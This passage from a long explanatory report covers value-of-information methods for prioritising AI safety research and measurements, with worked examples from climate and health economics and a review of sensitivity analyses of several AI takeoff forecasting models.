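A funder of AI safety research might choose between improving the monitoring of current AI systems, which could help within months, and training new researchers, which could take years to help. Suppose that a quick project produces a benefit of 1, and that a slow one produces 3 if AI takes at least five years to automate research and nothing otherwise. The slow project is better on average if the chance of having five years is above one in three. If the chance is exactly one in three, knowing the date before choosing would raise the average benefit by about 0.67 per project. If the chance is only one in ten, it would raise it by 0.2.

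The date of automation is the most useful quantity to measure here. Whether r is above 1 matters less, unless a slow takeoff after that date would leave time to use the results of late projects. A government that accepts the same forecast can therefore rank these quantities differently.

A real funder would usually support some projects of each kind, because the tenth project of a kind tends to be less promising than the first. Even a rough study can be useful to such a funder, since a small change in the forecast justifies moving a little money, whereas a company facing a yes-or-no question gains nothing from a study too weak to change its answer. The funder's problem is closer to that of the forecaster who is penalised by the square of the error, so the usual sensitivity measures should suit it better. The funder can also correct some mistakes in the next round of grants, so ignorance does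 less harm.

### Scoring questions without naming a decision

Researchers often want to know which questions matter before anyone has specified a decision. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of one way to find such questions, carried out at the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change it.

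The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their probability of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. The score, which the researchers call value of information, is based on the expected change in belief. If the change is measured as a plain difference in probability, the calculation is:

Expected change = P(C) × |P(U | C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U | not C) − P(U)|

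C is the event the question asks about, and U is extinction caused by AI. Suppose a forecaster gives C a probability of 10% and U a probability of 1%, and would raise U to 2% if C happened. If C does not happen, the forecaster must lower U to about 0.89% to be consistent. The expected size of the change is 0.2 percentage points. If C instead had a probability of one in a thousand and would raise U to 50%, the expected size would be only about 0.1 points, because C would almost certainly not happen.

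McCaslin and colleagues report the scores as a percentage of the maximum possible value. They compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. Among questions that would be settled later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

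The top question, with a score of 6.34%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technology behind current AI systems, scored 1.68%. The highest-scoring platform question, about success in aligning superhuman AI, scored 0.28%.

These rankings depend on who is asked. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had aligned advanced AI. McCaslin and colleagues consider the evidence for this difference weak because the groups were small. They also warn that the forecasters had to make quick judgments about very unlikely events many decades away.

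The score leaves out what a person could do with the answer. A government that would pause development only if the risk of extinction exceeded 5% would not act differently if the risk rose from 1% to 2%. Timing also matters, because a positive answer to the top question would arrive only after many people had died. An earlier sign that moved beliefs less could be worth more if it came in time to prevent those deaths. The score is still useful for finding candidate measurements, but choosing among them requires knowing which decision they would inform and when it must be made.

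### A full calculation from climate policy

Climate economists have calculated how much better information would be worth to a decision. *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response* (Hope, 2015) estimates the value of knowing more accurately how quickly the planet warms. The transient climate response is the rise in average global temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide has grown by 1% a year for 70 years, roughly doubling. Cambridge Judge Business School (2015), where Hope worked, gives the traditional range as 1°C to 2.8°C.

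The decision was how much carbon dioxide the world should emit over time. Hope used PAGE09, a model that combines the climate with the economy, to find the emissions that best balance the cost of cutting them against the damage from warming. If warming turns out to be fast, deeper cuts are worthwhile, and if it is slow, the world can save money by cutting less.

Halving the range of uncertainty was worth about $10.3 trillion in present value if scientists managed it in time to adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if the adjustment came in 2030. These figures are closer to the value of a study than to the value of perfect information, because they assume a realistic improvement in knowledge.

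The sum rests on a large assumption in Hope's model, that a single decision-maker sets the best emissions for the whole world. In reality, many governments set their own policies, and if they don't respond to new evidence as the model assumes, the true value would be lower. The result also depends on the model's estimates of damage and on how much it discounts costs far in the future.

An analyst of takeoff could use the same method, replacing the climate response with r and emissions cuts with restrictions on AI development. Delay would probably matter much more. Waiting ten years reduced the value of the climate research by only 6%, but a takeoff could be over in that time.

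### When rivals react to the findings

Good's theorem guarantees that free information does no harm on average, but it covers only a single decision-maker, and AI companies compete with each other. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first released in 2013, shows how information can make a race between AI teams more dangerous. In the paper's model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

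Suppose two teams have capabilities that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither knows any capabilities, including its own, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. A higher level would reduce a team's chance of winning too much, and a lower one would make winning too dangerous.

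If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The average lead is one-third, so two-thirds of races end in disaster. Keeping the measurements private does not help in this example. If each team learns only its own capability, the average risk is again two-thirds, because weaker teams cut their precautions to keep a chance of winning.

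Published measurements can also help rivals directly. When METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration, Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence, saying the details could speed up other developers.

One reply is that the model considers only information about capability and does not let the teams make agreements. If both teams could commit to full safety and check that the other complied, no race would end in disaster. Before learning who was ahead, each team would have a one-half chance of winning safely, compared with one-quarter in the race without information. Even a team that learned it was behind would gain from the agreement, as long as it preferred a rival's safe victory to a disaster. Similarly, Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' precautions applies only if the company has strong evidence of what those precautions are.

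The reply is convincing for measurements of safety practices, because these measurements make agreements easier to enforce. It is weaker for measurements of one company's acceleration. Governments may learn from these that a takeoff is near, but competitors also learn how quickly they would have to move to keep up. Where nobody can enforce an agreement, an analyst should subtract the harm of a faster race from the measurement's value, and consider giving the result to a regulator without publishing it.

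## How is this calculated for a model with dozens of inputs?

The government in the earlier example faced only four possible cases, so a small table was enough. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 inputs, many of which can take any value within a range, so nobody can list every combination. Analysts instead estimate information values by running the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, much as forecasters do to produce the forecast.

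Takeoff models produce dates, so the analyst first has to convert each run's result into a loss for each option. If an option, such as pausing development, would change the takeoff itself, the analyst has to run the model separately for each option, using the same random inputs each time.

The EVPI, the value of learning everything, then takes almost no extra work. The analyst averages the lowest loss from each run and subtracts that from the average loss of the single best option. The EVPPI, the value of learning one quantity, is harder to calculate because the other inputs stay uncertain.

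### A simulation inside a simulation

The most direct method follows the definition of EVPPI. To value knowledge of the difficulty exponent β, the analyst would:

1. Draw a value of β from its distribution.
2. Hold β at that value, draw all the other inputs 1,000 times, and run the model each time.
3. Average each option's losses over the 1,000 runs and record the lowest average.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for 1,000 values of β, and average the recorded losses.
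5. Subtract the result from the average loss of the best option without information.

This nested simulation takes a million runs for one input. If each run took a tenth of a second, valuing β would take 28 hours, and valuing 33 inputs one at a time would take 38 days. Some models need far more computation. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) describes a typical health model that simulates 10,000 patients in every run, so a million runs would simulate 10 billion patients.

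Extra runs also improve the estimate slowly. Halving the error takes four times as many runs in an ordinary simulation. Goda shows that it takes about 16 times as many in a nested simulation with equally large inner and outer loops.

Small inner loops also make information look more valuable than it is. Step 3 picks the lowest of several averages, and each average contains random error. An option that has a low average by chance is more likely to be picked, so the recorded loss is too low on average.

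Suppose the government from the earlier example could learn something irrelevant to takeoff. Waiting still causes a loss of 100 with a probability of 0.2, and preparing still costs 30, so the true value of this information is zero. But if the inner loop has only five runs, the harm will occur in two or more of them 26% of the time, and preparing will then seem better. The calculated value of the information would therefore average 3.9. With ten inner runs the average would be 1.6, and with 100 it would be about 0.01.

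### One set of runs for every input

Strong and colleagues developed a method that needs only the runs a forecaster has already saved. In 10,000 saved runs, hardly any two have exactly the same β, but many have similar values. Plotting the loss from waiting against β gives a cloud of points, because the other inputs also affect the loss. A smooth curve through the middle of the cloud estimates the average loss at each value of β, which is what the inner loop of a nested simulation calculates.

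The analyst fits one curve for each option, then picks the option with the lowest curve at each run's value of β:

```
q = the column of saved runs to be valued, such as β

for each option d:
    loss[d] = loss from option d in each run
    fit[d]  = smooth curve of loss[d] against q,
              evaluated at each run's value of q

best_now   = lowest, over options, of mean(fit[d])
best_later = mean, over runs, of the lowest fit[d] in that run

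value of learning q = best_now − best_later
```

To value another input, the analyst changes the first line and fits new curves. Strong and colleagues give a few-line version in the statistical language R. They tested it on a hypothetical choice between two drugs, where the unknown was the share of patients who respond to each drug.

| Method | Model runs | Estimated value | Standard error | Computing time |
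|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, 1,000 outer × 10 inner | 10,000 | £228 | £15 | 3 seconds |
| Nested, 100 × 100 | 10,000 | £77 | £22 | 3 seconds |
| Nested, 10,000 × 1,000 | 10 million | £69 | £4 | 1.8 hours |
| Nested, 10,000 × 10,000 | 100 million | £68 | £1 | 17.7 hours |
| Regression | 10,000 | £63 | £10 | 1 second, plus the saved runs |

The bias is largest in the first row. The estimate there, £228, is more than three times too high, but its standard error alone would make it look fairly precise. Strong and colleagues estimate that a nested simulation would need about 10 million runs to match the accuracy the regression achieves with 10,000.

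The review by Heath and colleagues compared five methods on a model of influenza vaccination with 28 inputs. All five agreed on the two inputs most worth knowing. Nested simulation took about 55 minutes per input, while the slower of two regression methods took two to four seconds. The other two methods, also fast, sort the runs by the input and divide them into groups. In one of these, the estimate depends heavily on the number of groups: it approaches the EVPI with very many and is near zero with very few.

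The methods disagreed more about the less valuable inputs. Nested simulation put several at 0.06 or 0.07, while a regression put them at zero, and the estimate of the loss without information had an error of about 0.04. Small differences in such a ranking therefore mean little. Regression can also make a worthless input look valuable if the curve follows the noise in individual runs. A simple check is to add a column of random numbers to the saved runs and estimate its value in the same way. If an input scores no higher than the random numbers, the analyst has no evidence that it is worth measuring.

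### Inputs that belong together

Nested simulation is harder when inputs are correlated, because fixing one input changes the likely values of the others. The analyst then has to draw the others from their distribution given the fixed value, which can be difficult to work out. Regression avoids this step because the saved runs already contain whatever correlations the forecaster included.

This calculation can't recover a correlation that the forecaster left out. For example, past data might give a good estimate of the ratio α/β but not of either exponent separately. A high α would then usually go with a high β, so learning one would reveal much about the other. Kwa's model for METR draws its underlying inputs independently, so an analyst using its saved runs would miss this correlation and could misjudge the value of measuring either exponent.

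Some inputs matter only in combination. When preparing cost 60 in the earlier example, learning only the automation date or only whether r exceeded 1 was worth nothing, but learning both was worth 8. To find such cases, the analyst has to fit the losses with a surface that lets the two quantities interact, because the harm depends on their combination. In this example, such a surface would give the correct value of 8 for the pair, while adding a separate curve for each quantity would give 2.

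Fitting a surface to a larger group of inputs soon takes too much data. If a surface for one input has five coefficients, a surface for six interacting inputs has 5⁶ = 15,625, which is more than the number of runs in a set of 10,000. For such groups, Strong and colleagues recommend Gaussian process regression, which assumes that runs with similar inputs have similar average losses. It took about three minutes for 10,000 runs, and the time rises with the cube of the number of runs. *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2015) presents a faster version for large groups.

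An analyst also has to choose which groups to try. A model with 33 inputs has 528 pairs, 5,456 groups of three, and more than eight billion groups in all. Strong and colleagues grouped inputs that a single study could inform. In a simpler version of their drug example, learning how many patients respond was worth £248, and the value rose to £841 if the study also showed how much a response improves patients' quality of life. A trial could cover the second group by asking patients a few more questions. For a takeoff model, α and β would be a natural group, because a study of how past research effort turned into software progress would inform both.

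### Valuing a measurement of the model's output

The model calculates some of the quantities worth measuring from its inputs. Today's acceleration, for example, depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, α and several other inputs. If the forecaster saves the acceleration in each run as another column, the analyst can calculate the value of knowing today's acceleration exactly, using the same method as for β.

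A real study would measure the input with some error. *Estimating the expected value of sample information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2015) extends the regression method to this case. For each saved run, the analyst simulates the result the study would produce if that run were true. If the study's error has a standard deviation of 0.4, a run with an acceleration of 1.8 might produce a measurement of 2.1. The analyst then fits the losses to these simulated measurements and continues as before. The answer is the value of this study, which the analyst can compare with its cost.

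Once someone takes a real measurement, the analyst can use the same runs to update the forecast. The simplest way is to keep only the runs that match the measurement, as the AI Futures Project does with its own model. If the measured acceleration is 2, the analyst might keep runs where it is between 1.9 and 2.1 and look at how long takeoff lasts in those.

A more precise way is to keep every run and weight it by how likely the measurement would be if that run were true. For a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the weight is:

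weight = exp(−(acceleration in the run − measured acceleration)² / 2s²)

With s = 0.4 and a measurement of 2, a run with an acceleration of 2 has a weight of 1, a run at 2.4 has 0.61, and a run at 3.2 has 0.01. In *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently*, Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2019) describe how analysts can also use such weights to estimate a study's value in advance, by repeating the weighting for many simulated results. Unlike the regression method, this requires the analyst to be able to write down the probability of each result.

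Hydrologists use a related technique, history matching, to estimate the value of data. *A model uncertainty quantification protocol for evaluating the value of observation data* (Fienen, Schachter and Hunt, 2025) applies it to a model of groundwater around the Mississippi and measures the worth of observations by how much they narrow a forecast. This has the same weakness as the variance measures discussed earlier, because a narrower forecast may leave the decision unchanged. A surprising measurement can also be very useful even though it makes a takeoff forecast less certain. If it raised the probability that r exceeds 1 from 10% to 50%, it would increase the uncertainty about r but might persuade a government to prepare.

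Matching works poorly when few runs fit the observations. If five independent observations each match 20% of runs, only about three runs in 10,000 match all five. The forecaster then needs many more runs, or has to draw them from the part of the range that fits. The forecaster could also count evidence twice if the same measurement was already used to choose the input ranges. If no run comes close to the observations, the model's equations may be wrong, and reweighting the runs can't correct that.

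### When the model itself may be wrong

All the methods so far treat the model as correct and only its inputs as uncertain. An analyst can relax this assumption by using several models and giving each a weight. Suppose the harm would cost 100, and one takeoff model gives it a 20% chance while another gives it 50%. With equal weights, waiting costs 35 on average, so a government that can prepare at a cost of 30 does so. If it could learn which model was right, it would wait under the first and prepare under the second, at an average cost of 25. Learning which model is right is therefore worth 5. With real models, an analyst could pool their saved runs in proportion to the weights, add a column recording which model produced each run, and calculate the value of knowing that column.

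The weights are difficult to justify. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, point out that weighting models by their fit to data will eventually favour the true model only if it is among those considered. Health economists also rarely have data on the long-term outcomes their models predict. Takeoff forecasters have the same problem, since nobody has observed a takeoff. Two models could fit data from the past decade equally well and still disagree about what happens when research labour grows a hundredfold. Averaging also doesn't account for uncertainty about an assumption that all the models share.

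Strong and colleagues propose keeping one model and adding error terms to its parts. For instance, a modeller who doubts the curve relating effective compute to automation could let the automated share be somewhat higher or lower than the curve implies. The modeller has to judge how large each error might be, but this should be easier than judging the error in the final forecast. The error terms become extra inputs, which the analyst can value like any others.

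Strong's doctoral thesis (2012) works through an example using a model that estimated the benefit of prescribing exercise, after costs, at £247 per person, with a 77% chance that the benefit was positive. Adding 48 error terms left the estimate at £247 but lowered that chance to 66%. Uncertainty about the equations contributed twice as much to the variance of the result as uncertainty about the original inputs. Most of the uncertainty about the equations came from those that predict how many people will develop each disease.

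Those equations assumed that the share of people who keep exercising stays constant over the years. When Strong let it decline, the estimated benefit fell to £71. The error terms had shown which part of the model to improve, but not whether it made the estimate too high or too low. They also depended on Strong's judgement that a typical error was about 5%, although halving or doubling this for different parts of the model produced much the same ranking.

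Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, use the value of learning all the error terms as a rough upper limit on what they call the "expected value of model improvement". If this limit is small compared with the value of learning the inputs, the model is good enough for the decision, and effort should go into measuring the inputs. If it is large, a forecaster might gain more from improving the model than from measuring β more precisely for use in the existing one. The limit covers only errors that the modeller has allowed for, not those caused by mechanisms nobody has thought of.

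### When the probabilities are themselves in doubt

Sometimes the evidence does not justify any particular set of probabilities. In the example with two takeoff models, suppose the analyst can say only that the weight on the more alarming model should be between 0.1 and 0.5. Learning which model is right is worth 2 if the weight is 0.1 and 5 if it is 0.5. It is worth the most, about 6.7, when the weight is one-third, because waiting and preparing are then equally good. An analyst who checked only 0.1 and 0.5 would miss this maximum.

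*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) develops this approach with a model of a treatment for the side effects of chemotherapy. Under the reference probabilities, perfect information was worth £329 per patient. Iskandar then combined different defensible sources of evidence into 12 alternative sets of probabilities, and also allowed mixtures of them. Across all of these, the value ranged from £84 to £514, and the best treatment varied. None of the 12 alone gave a value above £349, so here too the maximum came from a mixture.

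A range like this shows which conclusions depend on the choice of probabilities. Here, perfect information would be worth buying at £50 per patient under every choice and at £800 under none. At £250, the answer depends on which probabilities the analyst accepts, although the purchase would have seemed clearly worthwhile from the reference figure alone.

Choosing how to act requires a rule in addition to the range. A very cautious person might choose the option whose average result is best under the least favourable probabilities. For that person, perfect information about the chemotherapy decision was worth £189. The value under this rule can even fall outside the range. For example, one option might gain 1 in the first of two situations and lose 1 in the second, while the other option does the reverse. A cautious person with no idea of the probabilities can guarantee only that they lose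 no more than 1 on average. Perfect information guarantees a gain of 1, so it is worth 2 to them, although it would be worth at most 1 under any single probability.

Iskandar also explains that, under this cautious rule, free information can have negative value if the person has to act on whatever they learn, but not if they can choose a plan in advance and one of the available plans is to ignore the finding.

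If an analyst can defend a set of weights, Iskandar recommends using them to average the distributions and then doing the ordinary calculation. Otherwise, the analyst could treat several forecasters' input distributions as the alternatives. The resulting range would depend on which forecasters the analyst included. If one forecaster were almost certain that r is below 1, learning r would be worth almost nothing under that forecaster's probabilities, so the bottom of the range would be close to zero however much the others disagreed.

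## Which inputs move the published forecasts most?

No one appears to have published a formal value-of-information analysis of a takeoff model. Forecasters have instead published sensitivity analyses, which rank inputs by their effect on a forecast date or duration. These rankings can suggest what to measure, but they depend on how the model works, what it forecasts and how widely the forecaster let each input vary.

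### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, programmed the model behind Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy and ran its simulations. Davidson gave each input a conservative value, which slows takeoff, and an aggressive value, which speeds it up. The analysis moved one input at a time between the two and held the others fixed. Davidson ranked seven inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff:

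1. The training requirement, meaning the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. The gap in effective compute between that AI and one that can do 20% of the tasks.
3. How much faster research goes when research effort doubles.
4. How much software improves for a given amount of research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
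7. How far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". One weakness is that the top two inputs, the training requirement and the gap, depend on each other. The gap can't be wider than the distance left to the training requirement, so a low requirement rules out a wide gap. When Davidson sampled all the inputs jointly and discarded impossible combinations, the median gap shrank from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

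Davidson also ran the whole simulation twice with different training requirements, and comparing the two runs is more informative than the ranking. The table gives each requirement as the number of arithmetic operations training would take with 2020 algorithms.

| | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| AI can automate all cognitive tasks: earliest 10% of runs | by 2029.6 | by 2027.0 |
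| Half of runs | by 2043.3 | by 2033.7 |
| 80% of runs | by 2070.3 | by 2044.1 |
| Length of takeoff: shortest 10% of runs | up to 0.8 years | up to 0.5 years |
| Half of runs | up to 2.9 years | up to 1.7 years |
| 90% of runs | up to 12.5 years | up to 6.1 years |

Lowering the requirement brought the median date forward by almost ten years but brought the earliest tenth of runs forward by less than three. A government that mainly wants to be ready for an early takeoff would therefore learn less from a better estimate of the requirement than the shift in the median suggests.

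An input can also move two forecasts in opposite directions. If the training requirement stays the same, a narrower gap makes takeoff shorter but delays full automation, because useful AI arrives later and has less time to speed up the research. A government could therefore learn from a single measurement that it has longer to prepare but less time to react once takeoff begins.

Some of the model's assumptions soon proved badly wrong. The original version assumed effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, but *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts the growth at about 12-fold, using newer data from Epoch AI. With that change and a revised training requirement, the model's date for full automation moves to around 2030. A sensitivity analysis varies each input only within the range the modeller allows, so an input can look unimportant because the modeller was too sure of its value.

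### GATE has no published ranking

Epoch AI later built a larger model of AI and the economy, described in *GATE* (2025). It has more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. In the model, investment pays for computing power and research, which let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The equation for software progress resembles Kwa's and has an exponent that plays the same role as β, but it takes total research spending as its input.

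The GATE paper has no section on sensitivity analysis. Epoch AI wrote in its announcement, *GATE* (2025), that it was still studying how robust the results were and planned a second paper on the model's predictions.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations that add three optional features to the model: investors who are uncertain about AI, workers who can't easily change jobs, and companies that don't capture all the benefits of their research. The simulated economy still grew explosively around the point of full automation. With 40% of tasks automated, it was already growing by 12% a year, compared with a recent average of about 3%. This suggests that the prediction of explosive growth doesn't depend on leaving those features out, but it doesn't show which input matters most.

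Ranking GATE's inputs would be difficult because a computer has to search for the best investment plan, and Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the search can fail for some settings. It advises users to change the settings slightly and see whether the results change a lot, which might reveal an error. Someone running a careless sensitivity analysis would mistake that large change for evidence that the input was important.

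Investment also responds to the other inputs, because a single planner in the model chooses how much to spend on AI. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends about 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI considers unrealistic. Lowering the training requirement would also change the planner's spending, and the new date would reflect both changes.

A value-of-information calculation needs someone who makes a choice, so it would help that *GATE* has a planner. With the uncertainty feature on, investors don't know how much compute automation requires, and they revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do. An analyst could calculate the value of knowing the requirement by comparing this outcome with one in which investors knew it from the start. But the planner's objective includes only consumption, so the analyst would have to add the harm from a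 dangerous takeoff before using the model to decide whether to slow AI down.

### The date of the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. Different inputs dominate the two forecasts.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), the forecast date of the Automated Coder depends on time horizons. An AI with an 80% time horizon of four hours succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people four hours. METR measures these horizons on software tasks. The forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extend the trend in measured horizons to estimate how much effective compute would produce it.

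The most influential input determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. The forecasters call it the doubling difficulty growth factor, or d. If the first doubling takes an increase of τ orders of magnitude in effective compute, the second takes d × τ and the third d² × τ. The increase needed for n doublings is then:

τ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is 1, every doubling takes the same increase, so the total is n × τ. If d is below 1, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of only τ / (1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute.

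The next table is an illustration that starts from a horizon of four hours, with a first doubling that takes five months and effective compute that grows at a steady rate. Nine doublings give a horizon of about one working year, and 16 give about 130 working years.

| d | Time to reach one working year | Time to reach 130 working years | Time to reach an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 31 months | 41 months | 50 months |
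| 0.92 | 33 months | 46 months | 63 months |
| 1.00 | 45 months | 80 months | never |
| 1.05 | 55 months | 118 months | never |

The forecasters are also very unsure what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo wonders whether one month is enough or 100 years is necessary. In the table, raising the requirement from one year to 130 years adds 35 months if d is 1, but only 13 months if d is 0.92. The requirement's importance depends on d, so an analyst should assess the two together.

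Kwa reports in the note for METR that changing d alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, the date under ordinary exponential growth. When Kokotajlo switched to exponential growth with different values for the other inputs, the date moved only from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, exponential growth would put the Automated Coder in 2030. Uncertainty about d can therefore shift the forecast by decades or by only a year or so, depending on the values chosen for the other inputs.

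### titotal's criticism

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of an earlier version of this model. The AI Futures Project had released that version with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The earlier version gave a 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth, and in those runs it always set d to 0.9. titotal objected that d was one of the most influential numbers in the model, but the forecasters had put no range on it and had given little reason for choosing 0.9.

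titotal also pointed out a strange property of the formula. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Another critic lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat beyond the Automated Coder, was still 2035.

The most serious objection was that the data could not show which curve was right. titotal drew two curves that fitted METR's measurements closely and had the same number of adjustable parameters. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

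*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agrees that many curves fit the data, but gives two conceptual arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. First, an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because the horizon compares AI with people. If such an AI needs only a finite amount of effective compute, the trend has to become faster than exponential at some point. Second, long tasks rely on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

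The first argument is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish when the trend will speed up. The forecasters accept that growth could stay close to exponential until AI is nearly at that level, though they consider this unlikely. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated how hard successive doublings would be without looking at the resulting forecast. Lifland expected a substantial speed-up for tasks lasting weeks to months, and concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons. Knowing the right value of d would therefore not be enough if the formula has the wrong shape.

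The forecasters' answer to the nanosecond test is convincing. They argue that if doublings get easier as the horizon grows, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time. Changing the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time therefore produces a combination that nobody believes. The same problem can affect any sensitivity analysis that changes linked inputs one at a time.

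Correcting the errors and weaknesses that titotal and another critic found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Titotal's main correction alone accounted for nine months of the delay. The December 2025 model gives d a range, with a median of 0.92, but the forecasters now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight from the start.

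Changes to the model's structure mattered more than new values for its inputs. With every input at its median, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, about two of those five years came from a smaller benefit from AI help, after the forecasters fixed an error and allowed for software progress getting harder. Adding experiment compute to the model accounted for another year. The remaining two came from slower expected growth in staff and computing power, and other revised inputs. A sensitivity analysis of the old model could not have shown that experiment compute mattered, because the model did not include it.

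In August 2026, the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone. It now combines forecasts based on time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift, and gives uplift the most weight. The forecasters find it easier to judge what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what horizon it would need, and the uplift forecast depends much less on the shape of the curve than the time-horizon forecast does.

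This made d less important to the forecast, even though nobody had measured it any better, and made today's uplift and how fast it is rising more worth measuring. The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, but he chose the inputs for all of them. The forecasters acknowledge that they might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

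### From the Automated Coder to superintelligence

Once AI can do all the coding, the time horizon no longer matters directly. The time from then to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Writing code faster helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments, so it benefits from better taste, which helps it learn more from each experiment.

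Suppose research taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. If only taste improves, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to S^(m−β), so growth accelerates as S rises if m > β. This is the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with m in place of α.

With Lifland's median inputs, m is smaller than β, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations reported in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, each doubling is faster than the last. Growth in computing power also contributes, so takeoff can be short even without self-sustaining acceleration. Superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within three years in 43% of runs. Lifland raises this estimate to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

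Several other inputs could each lengthen this period to more than six and a half years. One is how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute. Another is how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour, which the forecasters put at between 2 and 201 times the normal speed (90% range). Knowing d precisely would do little to reduce the uncertainty in any of these inputs.

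The two forecasts are still connected. If taste alone were improving, each doubling would take at most about 70% as long as the one before in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. If the model is right, evidence that a superhuman coder will arrive early should therefore also raise the expected speed of takeoff. Part of the connection comes from correlations that the forecasters chose, and Kokotajlo is not sure that they are correct. A later takeoff could also be very fast, because it would begin with much more computing power.

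### Why the labour share hardly matters to Kwa's date

Kwa's eight-input model leaves out time horizons because Kwa considers them too poorly defined to give a reliable value for d. It also has no separate input for research taste. Kwa's ranking therefore can't include the inputs that dominate the AI Futures Project's two forecasts.

In the analysis for METR, Kwa sets one input to a series of values, draws the others from their distributions each time, and records the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. This is better than holding the other inputs at their best guesses, because the result doesn't depend on one guess for each.

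The difficulty exponent β and the speed at which capability turns into automation affect the forecasts most because software improves so much in this model, at least 1,000-fold by 2035 in most runs. After a 1,000-fold improvement, the same researchers and computers produce about an eighth of the original percentage growth if β is 0.3, and a thousandth if β is 1.

The range for the speed of automation is just as wide. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end and about 240 million times as much at the slow end. Even so, the median date doesn't move far from 2032. A β of 0.9 delays it to 2034, and slow automation delays it to 2036 only near the slow end of Kwa's range.

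The labour share, α/(α + ζ), is the part of research output's response to its inputs that comes from labour. Kwa's range is 0.12 to 0.35. Where the share falls in that range makes little difference to the forecast date. A higher share gives more weight to automated labour, but computing power is also growing quickly. If labour and compute grow by similar amounts, their relative weights don't matter much.

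The next table illustrates this using Kwa's equation with α + ζ = 0.9. Labour here means effective labour, including the gain from automation.

| Growth in labour | Growth in compute | Research output, labour share 0.12 | Research output, labour share 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 100-fold | 63-fold | 63-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold | 16-fold |
| 100-fold | none | 1.6-fold | 4.3-fold |

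The labour share would become important if computing power stopped growing. A government might consider capping computing power to slow AI down, and the cap would work much better if the labour share were 0.12 than if it were 0.35. So an input that barely affects the forecast could determine whether a policy is worthwhile. To find such inputs, an analyst has to repeat the sensitivity analysis with the policy included in the model.

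### Effects on dates and effects on decisions

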